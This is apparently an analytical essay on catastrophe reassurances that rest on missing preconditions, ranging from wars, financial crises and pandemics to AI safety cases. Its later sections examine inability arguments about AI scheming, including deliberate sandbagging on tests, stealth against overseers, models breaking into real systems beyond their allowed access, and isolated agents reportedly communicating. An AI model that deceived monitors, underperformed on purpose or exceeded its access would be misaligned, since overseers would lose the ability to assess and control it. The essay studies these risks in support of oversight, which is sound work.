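| East Asia, 1997 | Government deficits | Mechanism, for one kind of currency crisis | Mainly Latin America in the 1980s | A run on private dollar debt | Crisis |
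| United States, 2008 | Uninsured bank depositors | Mechanism, for runs by depositors | Over 70 years of deposit insurance | Repos and money market funds | Crisis |
| Countries without a recent credit boom | Fast growth in credit and asset prices | Mechanism and past regularity | 50 crises | Losses abroad, or relapse after an earlier crisis | Crisis in 1.8% of years, against 4% overall |
| Influenza, 2009 | A subtype new to humans | Past regularity | Three pandemics | A pig version of a familiar subtype | Pandemic |
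| H5N1 since 1997 | Sustained spread between people | Necessary by definition | None needed | None | No H5N1 pandemic so far |
| Ebola, 2014 | A virus able to spread widely | Past regularity, partly explained by a mechanism | 19 outbreaks with more than ten victims | Slow isolation of patients in crowded cities | Epidemic in three countries |
| Coronavirus, 2020 | Spread without symptoms | Mechanism | Two related viruses | None; the virus did spread this way | Pandemic |

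Seven of the ten reassurances failed, but people studied those seven because something went wrong, so the table as a whole can't show how often such arguments fail. Only the rows on countries at peace and countries without a credit boom give a failure rate, because their data include every month or year in which nothing went wrong.

The table is more useful for comparing how the arguments worked. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

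1. Is there a mechanism that makes the condition necessary?
2. How many past cases support it, and how varied are they?
3. Could something else do the same job?
4. Is an actor looking for another route?
5. Can anyone observe the condition, and would its appearance leave time to act?

### Mechanisms that covered only part of the danger

Most of the failed reassurances relied on a causal mechanism, usually a correct one, but each mechanism ruled out only one version of the catastrophe. Egypt's weakness in the air was a good reason not to expect a war to reconquer Sinai, but it didn't rule out a smaller war. Balanced budgets protected East Asia only from the kind of currency crisis caused by government deficits.

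The H5N1 argument is stronger because its mechanism rules out every kind of pandemic from that virus.

One way to test a reassurance is to describe the catastrophe as a newspaper would on the day it happened, then check whether the missing precondition rules out that event. Russia had too few troops in February 2022 to conquer Ukraine, but that did not rule out the headline "Russia invades Ukraine."

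### Many cases from the same kind of place

Three flu pandemics and two coronaviruses were too few to establish much. The Ebola record was longer, but it came almost entirely from remote areas, so it was poor evidence about an outbreak that had reached Conakry, Guinea's capital.

The banking data are more varied, covering 42 countries over 66 years. Variety over time matters too, since even the Political Instability Task Force's worldwide model did relatively poorly after 2004.

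An analyst can often spot this problem in advance by asking how the present case differs from all the earlier ones. MSF did this in March 2014, when it pointed out how widely scattered the Ebola cases were.

### What the condition was supposed to do

An analyst can more easily find other routes to a catastrophe by asking what the missing precondition does. Missiles could protect Egypt's troops in place of aircraft. Nervous foreign lenders can drain a country's dollar reserves, as deficits do. A new flu subtype is dangerous because few people are immune to it, and few were immune to the pig version of H1N1 either.

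Nothing can substitute for the condition H5N1 is missing, because that condition is sustained spread between people. Many different genetic changes might allow the virus to spread this way, but a pandemic can't happen until one of them does.

The search for substitutes matters most when somebody wants the catastrophe or something that leads to it. If an opponent considers 20 ways around an obstacle, and each independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. A record of past attacks can't capture this risk, because the opponent can study the same record and choose a plan that isn't in it.

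The absence of an opponent is only partly reassuring, because bankers and pig farmers created new ways for a catastrophe to happen without trying to. An opponent may also believe there is no obstacle, as Putin apparently did in Ukraine. When a catastrophe depends on someone's decision, an analyst needs to know whether the precondition is present and whether that person thinks it is.

### Seeing the condition in time

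The coronavirus case shows the danger of assuming a condition is absent because nobody has measured it. Even a visible condition helps only if it appears early enough to act on. The warning time ranged from years for a credit boom to about two days for the run on Silicon Valley Bank. How much warning is enough depends on the response. An army can mobilise its reserves in two days, but a government that has to build a vaccine factory needs years.

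### When the answers conflict

A condition described by what it does is more likely to be necessary, but it is usually harder to observe. Analysts can count bombers, but to judge whether Egypt could "protect its troops from air attack by any means", they would have had to assess missiles, geography and Egyptian tactics, and they might have concluded that it already could. The absence of this broader condition would have been a much better reason to expect peace, though analysts could have reported it with confidence less often. A sensible compromise is to keep counting bombers and treat the count as evidence about the broader condition.

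The record and the mechanism can also support different conclusions. Past Ebola outbreaks suggested that new ones would stay small everywhere, but the mechanism suggested that this would happen only where health workers could quickly isolate patients, and the mechanism was the better guide. For civil wars, the record is more reliable because researchers have thousands of cases and know of no mechanism that would make recent violence necessary for a war to start.

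A reassurance is probably most misleading when it has a strong mechanism and a good record behind it but the opponent is determined. Israel's air superiority was real and had worked in 1967, so Sadat needed a plan that avoided it. In such cases the opponent's motive deserves more weight than the record.

The five questions fit these cases well partly because they were drawn from them. With only ten cases and five questions, some explanation was bound to fit. In a fair test, analysts would take a set of reassurances chosen without regard to how they turned out, answer the questions before the outcomes were known, and then check whether their answers predicted the outcomes better than the base rate did.

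### The chance that the argument is wrong

An analyst may answer all five questions favourably and still have made a mistake. In symbols, the correction that Ord and colleagues propose for flawed arguments is:

P(C) = P(C | sound) × P(sound) + P(C | flawed) × P(flawed)

If an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, there may still be a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then about one in ten thousand, and refining the argument until it gives one in a billion would leave that total almost unchanged. Allowing for a flaw hardly matters when the estimated risk is larger. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 0.2% rises only to 0.208%.

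The hardest number to choose is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A natural choice is the base rate, because someone who discovers that a reassurance is worthless has to return to their earlier estimate. With that choice, an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed can't lower the estimate below a tenth of the base rate, however impressive its reasoning. If the base rate is 2%, the estimate should be at least 0.2%.

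Serious errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. Many flawed papers don't warrant retraction, so the rate of serious errors should be higher. Arguments about what a foreign leader will do are surely flawed even more often.

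An influential analysis estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter". The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

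Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have been around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that his argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster if it was, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but 10²⁵ times as large as his figure.

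Mangano's published analysis, written with Steven Giddings, never gave a probability and was more persuasive for another reason. It offered three arguments, each of which would still apply if the previous one failed:

- Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate.
- Black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones in nature.
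- Stable black holes without a charge would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. The two main arguments that an invasion of Ukraine was unlikely were not independent.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it relies heavily on judgment about which mechanisms are plausible.

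### Two calculations about bombs

During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, some physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Extreme heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region gained more energy from fusion than it lost. Conservation of energy makes this condition strictly necessary.

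Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists found that the condition was absent because energy losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", whatever the temperature of the air. They added that reaching the dangerous temperatures would require far larger bombs, and that even then another kind of energy loss would stop the reaction.

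The scientists also chose pessimistic values for whatever they did not know, such as assuming that nitrogen nuclei react at least twice as readily as later evidence suggests. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated that no bomb could start a self-sustaining reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. The 1946 report was written a year after the first atomic test, so it may not give exactly the reasoning the scientists relied on in 1945.

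The United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Scientists had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but it reached 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers missed a substitute route. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly counted on only lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuels fusion. They are said to have treated lithium-7 as inert, but it produced tritium too. Ord and colleagues use this account as a dramatic example of a model that was too narrow.

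Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the explanation is false. Scientists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. Their estimate of how readily it produces tritium when hit by fast neutrons rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 contributed little to the explosion, and a separate calculation at Livermore gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other errors, perhaps in how the designers modelled materials under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be fully understood.

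Castle Bravo is still an example of a flawed argument with serious consequences, but it is no longer evidence for looking for a neglected ingredient. Correcting the treatment of lithium-7 before the test would have left most of the error in place. The other cases also call for caution, because a neat explanation of why a forecast failed can be accepted for decades and still be wrong.

The atmospheric calculation had more room for error than the Bravo forecast. The scientists studying the atmosphere only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they assumed the more dangerous case wherever they were unsure. The Bravo forecast had to be roughly accurate, because an error of a factor of two was enough to cause harm.

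### Imagining too many routes

Looking for ways a catastrophe could happen without its historical preconditions can make it seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than of the event itself. "Death from a car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing.

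Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by giving 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they gave 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses listed separately, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

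The higher figure was not necessarily worse, because the longer list may have reminded some doctors of diseases they had overlooked. A second experiment ruled out that explanation. Each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv judged one possible outcome for a patient who had had a heart attack:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
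| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

One of the four outcomes has to happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. No physician could have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, so naming an outcome was enough to make it seem more likely.

Listing routes to a catastrophe can remind readers of neglected ones, but it can also inflate their estimates of the risk. Before 2009, "a pandemic from Mexican pigs" would have been a useful reminder of a route that flu experts had neglected. Ten detailed stories about how H5N1 might mutate add little information, because they all describe the same missing step, but they could easily raise a reader's estimate. Leaving routes out can make the estimate too low, because people tend not to notice what a list of possible failures omits.

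Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For a catastrophe, this means describing the ways it could fail to happen in as much detail as the ways it could happen. Asking a yes-or-no question also helps. When they asked one group of medical students whether the heart patient would survive his hospital stay and another whether he would die, the average probabilities were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%.

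Listing more examples of a risk doesn't always make people judge it more likely. In experiments by the psychologist Wisniewski and his co-authors, naming an atypical example of a category made the whole category seem less likely. An analyst who illustrates the risk of war with a far-fetched scenario may therefore make readers more complacent.

Long-range forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts for periods of up to 25 years, made by 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters overestimated how many countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 group underestimated how many borders would change, although the error was statistically significant only over five years.

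Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other forecasters, while specialists in border disputes were not. This may be because building a bomb requires known technical steps, whereas a border can change through revolt, war or negotiation. The evidence is thin, since only 15 of the forecasters counted as proliferation specialists. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which is a crude scale for rare events.

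### The American swine flu vaccination of 1976

Imagined dangers can change what people do as well as what they believe. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned several serious brain conditions alongside sinusitis, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis. A scan costs far less than vaccinating a whole country, which the United States set out to do in 1976.

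That February, laboratories found that recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, had been infected with a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an account by two of the officials who ran the response. Blood tests indicated that the virus had spread from person to person, infecting more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Both requirements for a pandemic therefore seemed to be in place, but nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base.

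In March the government's vaccine advisory committee recommended immunising the population. One member wanted to make the vaccine and store it instead. The decision to vaccinate could have waited, but the decision to manufacture was urgent because producers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed.

President Gerald Ford announced the programme, which vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that also occurs without vaccination. Most experts concluded that there were more cases than chance would explain. With no sign of the virus spreading, officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came.

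A false alarm doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. The programme's budget was $137 million. If mass vaccination would have prevented $10 billion of harm in a pandemic, the money was well spent as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 1.4%, ignoring side effects. Sencer and Millar still defend the choice, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

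Vaccinating immediately is harder to justify when the alternative is stockpiling the vaccine. The best argument for it is that the virus could have spread faster than any vaccination campaign. If infections double every three days, they double 23 times in the ten weeks it took to vaccinate 45 million people, so a government that waited for a second outbreak might have protected very few. But the 1918 pandemic took months to develop after an early outbreak at an army base in April, according to the same account. A similar delay in 1976 would have left time to use a stockpile, and each month without new cases was another reason to keep it in storage.

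The government had no set time for weighing such evidence, and in 1977 Congress's auditors recommended that future programmes based on limited data include formal reviews. Sencer and Millar acknowledge that making the programme a presidential initiative also made it harder to change or stop. The December suspension also covered ordinary flu vaccines, so until February 1977 people at high risk could not get vaccinated against A/Victoria, the common strain that had caused most of the identified flu cases at Fort Dix.

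## AI models judged safe because they lack the abilities that serious harm requires

AI developers rely on a missing precondition when they argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability that serious harm would require. If a model can't write working attack code, for example, it can't give a hacker much help, even if its training has made it willing to. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

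### Why developers argue from inability

Developers present such arguments in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice goes back to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds of argument:

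- **Inability:** the system can't cause the harm.
- **Control:** the system could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it from doing so.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm, but people can trust it not to.

Showing that a model is trustworthy requires evidence about its aims, which is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on a company's alignment tests may show only that the model learned during training to do well on those tests. An inability argument doesn't need this evidence, because a developer can assume the worst about a model's aims and still conclude that it is safe.

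The argument still has to be right at every step. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model would not add to the risk of cyberattacks. They calculated that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each part, assuming the parts were independent and the conclusion needed all of them. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%.

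### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's models, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it covered use of the model inside the company. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

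1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if its aims were bad.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is a claim of necessity and the second is a claim of absence.

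DeepMind supported the stealth part of the first premise by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. AI systems would need the same exceptional stealth if they face oversight that is at least as good and resemble people in the ways that matter to overseers. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited a consensus among experts. The reasoning is that a model can't plan to evade its overseers without information about them.

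DeepMind tested the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and judged that the model fell short on both. The argument requires only one of these abilities to be missing, so it could still hold if DeepMind were wrong about the other.

DeepMind published its tests and listed many of the argument's weaknesses. A model might act faster than its overseers can respond, or have far more opportunities to do harm than any employee. It might be so good at coding that reviewers can't follow its work. A company might supervise AI less closely than it supervises staff to save money. DeepMind nevertheless expected the argument to hold in the near future.

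### What the external reviewers found

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They published their findings as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026). DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

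The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. This is a good way to counter a developer's optimism, but it also almost guarantees a long list of objections. Some of theirs concern the format of the case more than its substance. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide about deploying Gemini or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a deployment decision would require.

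The reviewers' most important finding was that DeepMind had not established the first premise. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph on the subject, which they described as an intuitive analogy.

The evidence that situational awareness is necessary was somewhat better. DeepMind cited two works for this claim. One, an essay by Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. The other also describes failures that require none, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it.

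The premise that severe harm from scheming requires great stealth lacks enough support, though it could still be true. Scheming requires some concealment almost by definition, but moderate stealth may be enough for severe harm. If so, a model could be dangerous even if it is much less stealthy than the most skilled humans.

DeepMind also did not define severe harm. The reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

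### Whether accidents count against a claim about sabotage

The reviewers' two main counterexamples to the first premise were accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because it is less than half their threshold.

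Nobody at either company was trying to cause harm or hide it, so the two accidents can't show that a saboteur could succeed without stealth. A defender of the narrow claim about scheming could reject both as counterexamples.

DeepMind's main claim, however, covered more than scheming. It stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this wording deliberately, because it expected oversight to prevent any kind of severe harm. One step in the argument is also that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the CrowdStrike outage contradicts.

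Accidents are also indirect evidence about sabotage. If a harmful change can get through by mistake, a saboteur might have succeeded by making the same change on purpose. But accidents make sabotage look easier than it is, because companies make so many changes. If oversight stops 99.9% of dangerous changes, a saboteur with one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. But if employees make 1,000 dangerous mistakes a year under the same oversight, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

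This defence is weaker for AI than for people, because a model that does the work of a whole department has as many opportunities to cause harm as the department does. DeepMind raised this doubt itself, among others.

The most relevant case is a third one, which the reviewers mention only briefly. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion after discovering huge unauthorised positions that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had concealed. Kerviel was secretly acting without his employer's approval, so the case is much closer to scheming than a faulty software update is. It supports DeepMind's view that this kind of harm takes some stealth. It also suggests that the required level is lower than DeepMind assumed, because Kerviel was a junior employee whose trades others at the bank had repeatedly questioned.

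Inferring that Kerviel had exceptional stealth from how long he succeeded would make the premise impossible to refute, because any success would count as proof of exceptional stealth. It would also mean that no test could show in advance that a model lacks exceptional stealth.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents don't refute DeepMind's premise about severe harm, because none was a catastrophe. They do show that a model can break into real systems after receiving false information about its circumstances, so a lack of situational awareness is a poor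 guarantee of safety.

### What the tests could show

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues thought the second premise had better support than the first, but only in a narrow form. They found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at the kinds of tasks DeepMind had designed, but weak evidence that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured much the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. The human results used for comparison came from very few people.

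DeepMind also tested the model largely on its own. In everyday use, a model may have tools, a memory of earlier work and information from its users, which can make up for abilities it lacks. To determine whether an ability is missing, an analyst has to examine the whole system that people will use.

As with surveillance for H5N1, a negative result from tests for a dangerous ability is reassuring only if the tests would probably have detected that ability. If there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, a negative result lowers that chance to 2.4% when the tests would detect it 90% of the time, but only to 11% when they would detect it half the time.

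A model that is good at deception might deliberately do badly on tests of stealth, so these tests are least sensitive when the ability is strongest. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling it out.

The same problem makes the absence of two abilities less reassuring than it seems. If each ability judged absent has a 10% chance of being present, the chance that both are present is 1% when the errors are independent, but about 5% when half of each 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a model that underperforms on every test.

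Better tests of a model's abilities wouldn't reduce doubt about the first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this premise is false and a 5% chance that the model has both abilities. Suppose also that the risk of severe harm is 1% in either case and zero otherwise. The total risk is then about 0.145%. Perfect tests that showed that the model lacks at least one of the abilities would lower the risk only to 0.1%, because there would still be a 10% chance that the premise is false.

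The reviewers add that engineers who build systems capable of severe harm often have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. The rule that Eypasch and colleagues gave surgeons implies that showing this through tests alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. This is a reason to use other evidence as well, as other industries do. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design process, and that test flights are only part of the evidence.

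### How the reassurance expires

DeepMind's argument covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. The external review came out eleven months after the original paper, long after that period had ended.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability cannot hold for long when developers are working to add that ability. Situational awareness makes a model more useful as an independent assistant, and so do some of the skills behind stealth, such as planning and understanding what other people believe. Israel's enemy in 1973 found a way to fight without the aircraft it lacked, whereas an AI company may supply the missing ability itself, for ordinary commercial reasons.

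The company may not know in advance when that will happen. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They conclude that developers need to keep updating the safety case.

In the earlier example, a 5% chance that the model had both abilities gave a total risk of 0.145%. If that chance rises to 50% for a model released six months later, the total risk rises to 0.55%, almost four times as high, and anyone still relying on the original tests would miss the increase.

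Some of the people who reviewed DeepMind's case later tried to use it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wanted Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company wanted the chance of any death, more than one injury or a loss of more than $10 million over three months to be below one in 10,000.

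DeepMind's argument was of little use for this purpose. The imaginary company's limit on losses was $10 million, a hundredth of the amount the reviewers had used to define severe harm. The argument also depended on DeepMind's oversight, which customers don't get with the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the argument was really a control argument, since its claim about stealth assumed that people would be watching.

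They kept the inability argument in their draft and added two other parts, physical limits on the robots and checks on the code. By the end they saw a strong case for removing the inability argument and expected to drop it from future versions. They thought many of the objections would defeat an inability argument used alone but mattered less when other safeguards could catch a dangerous change.

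They also expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. They point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during the incident.

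The same researcher led this paper and the April review, so the paper does not independently confirm the review. The company was fictional, and nobody had yet gathered evidence that the new safeguards would work. Still, the trial shows a practical limit of the inability argument that would exist even if DeepMind's conclusion about its own offices was correct.

That conclusion may well have been correct. No severe harm from scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro is publicly known. But severe harm would have been unlikely in any period of a few months even if both premises were wrong, so the lack of known harm is little evidence of the argument's quality.

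### Help with biology

Inability arguments also apply to people misusing AI. If a model can't help a novice carry out laboratory work, a common worry, that it could help novices make biological weapons, becomes less pressing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A model can answer questions about a technique correctly and still leave a beginner unable to perform it, so a trial that measures what people can do with its help is stronger evidence than a written exam.

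A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a real effect. Suppose a trial of this size split its participants evenly, and that 10% of those without AI succeeded. If AI help doubled the success rate to 20%, the trial would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. It would be much better at ruling out a very large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 50%.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns help with known types of weapon, and the higher one novel weapons.

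The two findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues measured how models from mid-2025 affected novices, while Anthropic made a judgment about a newer model. A cautious company may also treat a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is. Citing the trial in late 2026 as evidence that current models give novices no significant help would mean applying its results to models it did not test.

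Once a developer treats a model as having reached such a threshold, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is unable to help. The developer must show that its safeguards prevent the model from helping people who would cause serious harm.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports show how the case for low risk can change within a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant the assessment to apply to future models within a specified scope.

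By its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk as low instead of very low. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but it also made claims about the models' aims and about safeguards, so it did not rely on inability alone. Anthropic also noted that the models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed, and that abilities might change suddenly in larger models.

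In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

If the reviewers are right, the models were safe mostly because they lacked dangerous abilities, and Anthropic was working to make them more capable. The low estimate could be correct for the models of July 2026 and still give little reason for confidence about more capable ones. As the models improved, safety would have to come from safeguards and alignment training instead, and the reviewers thought these had weaker support.

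The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about whether Anthropic's models lacked the ability to do most AI research by themselves. A model with that ability might speed up progress so much that safety work could not keep up. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported an earlier claim that the risk of such a catastrophe was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

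The threshold exists to give people time to act before the dangerous ability arrives. If experts still can't agree almost four months later whether a model had crossed it, much of that time may be gone. DeepMind's case was supposed to cover only four months in total.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the tests, the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

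The best evidence may not be public. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year would last about six months.

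### What an inability argument needs

The five questions drawn from the historical cases explain why some inability arguments deserve more confidence than others. The first question is about mechanism, and the hardest part of answering it is justifying the claim that the missing ability is necessary for the harm. The claim that a model can't write a computer virus if it can't write code is about as secure as the claim that a flu virus can't cause a pandemic without spreading between people. It is less certain that a model needs the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because that depends on how well a particular company monitors its systems.

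The historical record can't show what a catastrophe caused by scheming AI would require, because none is known to have happened. DeepMind had to use cases involving human employees instead. Cases such as Kerviel's are useful for checking a proposed threshold, but a person, unlike an AI, can't work at the speed of a computer or in thousands of copies.

A search for substitute routes should therefore start from the harm and work backwards. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did this and found routes where stealth and situational awareness would help but aren't needed. In several of them, an employee gives a model too much access by mistake. A developer can narrow the safety claim to cover only scheming, which makes the claim easier to defend, but the developer then needs a separate argument about mistakes.

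DeepMind's argument allows that the model's aims may be bad, so the model itself could be looking for a way around the obstacle. The developer should therefore make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability in tests, give it the tools and information it will have in use, and check for deliberate underperformance.

Some people outside the companies rely on a different inability. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are too unreliable, for now, to take over from humans. He adds that the gap between what they can do and what they can do reliably will eventually close. His argument is reasonable for a takeover that would require a long series of steps to go right. It is weaker for smaller disasters, which an unreliable system can cause by failing. An attempt that fails can also do great harm, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did.

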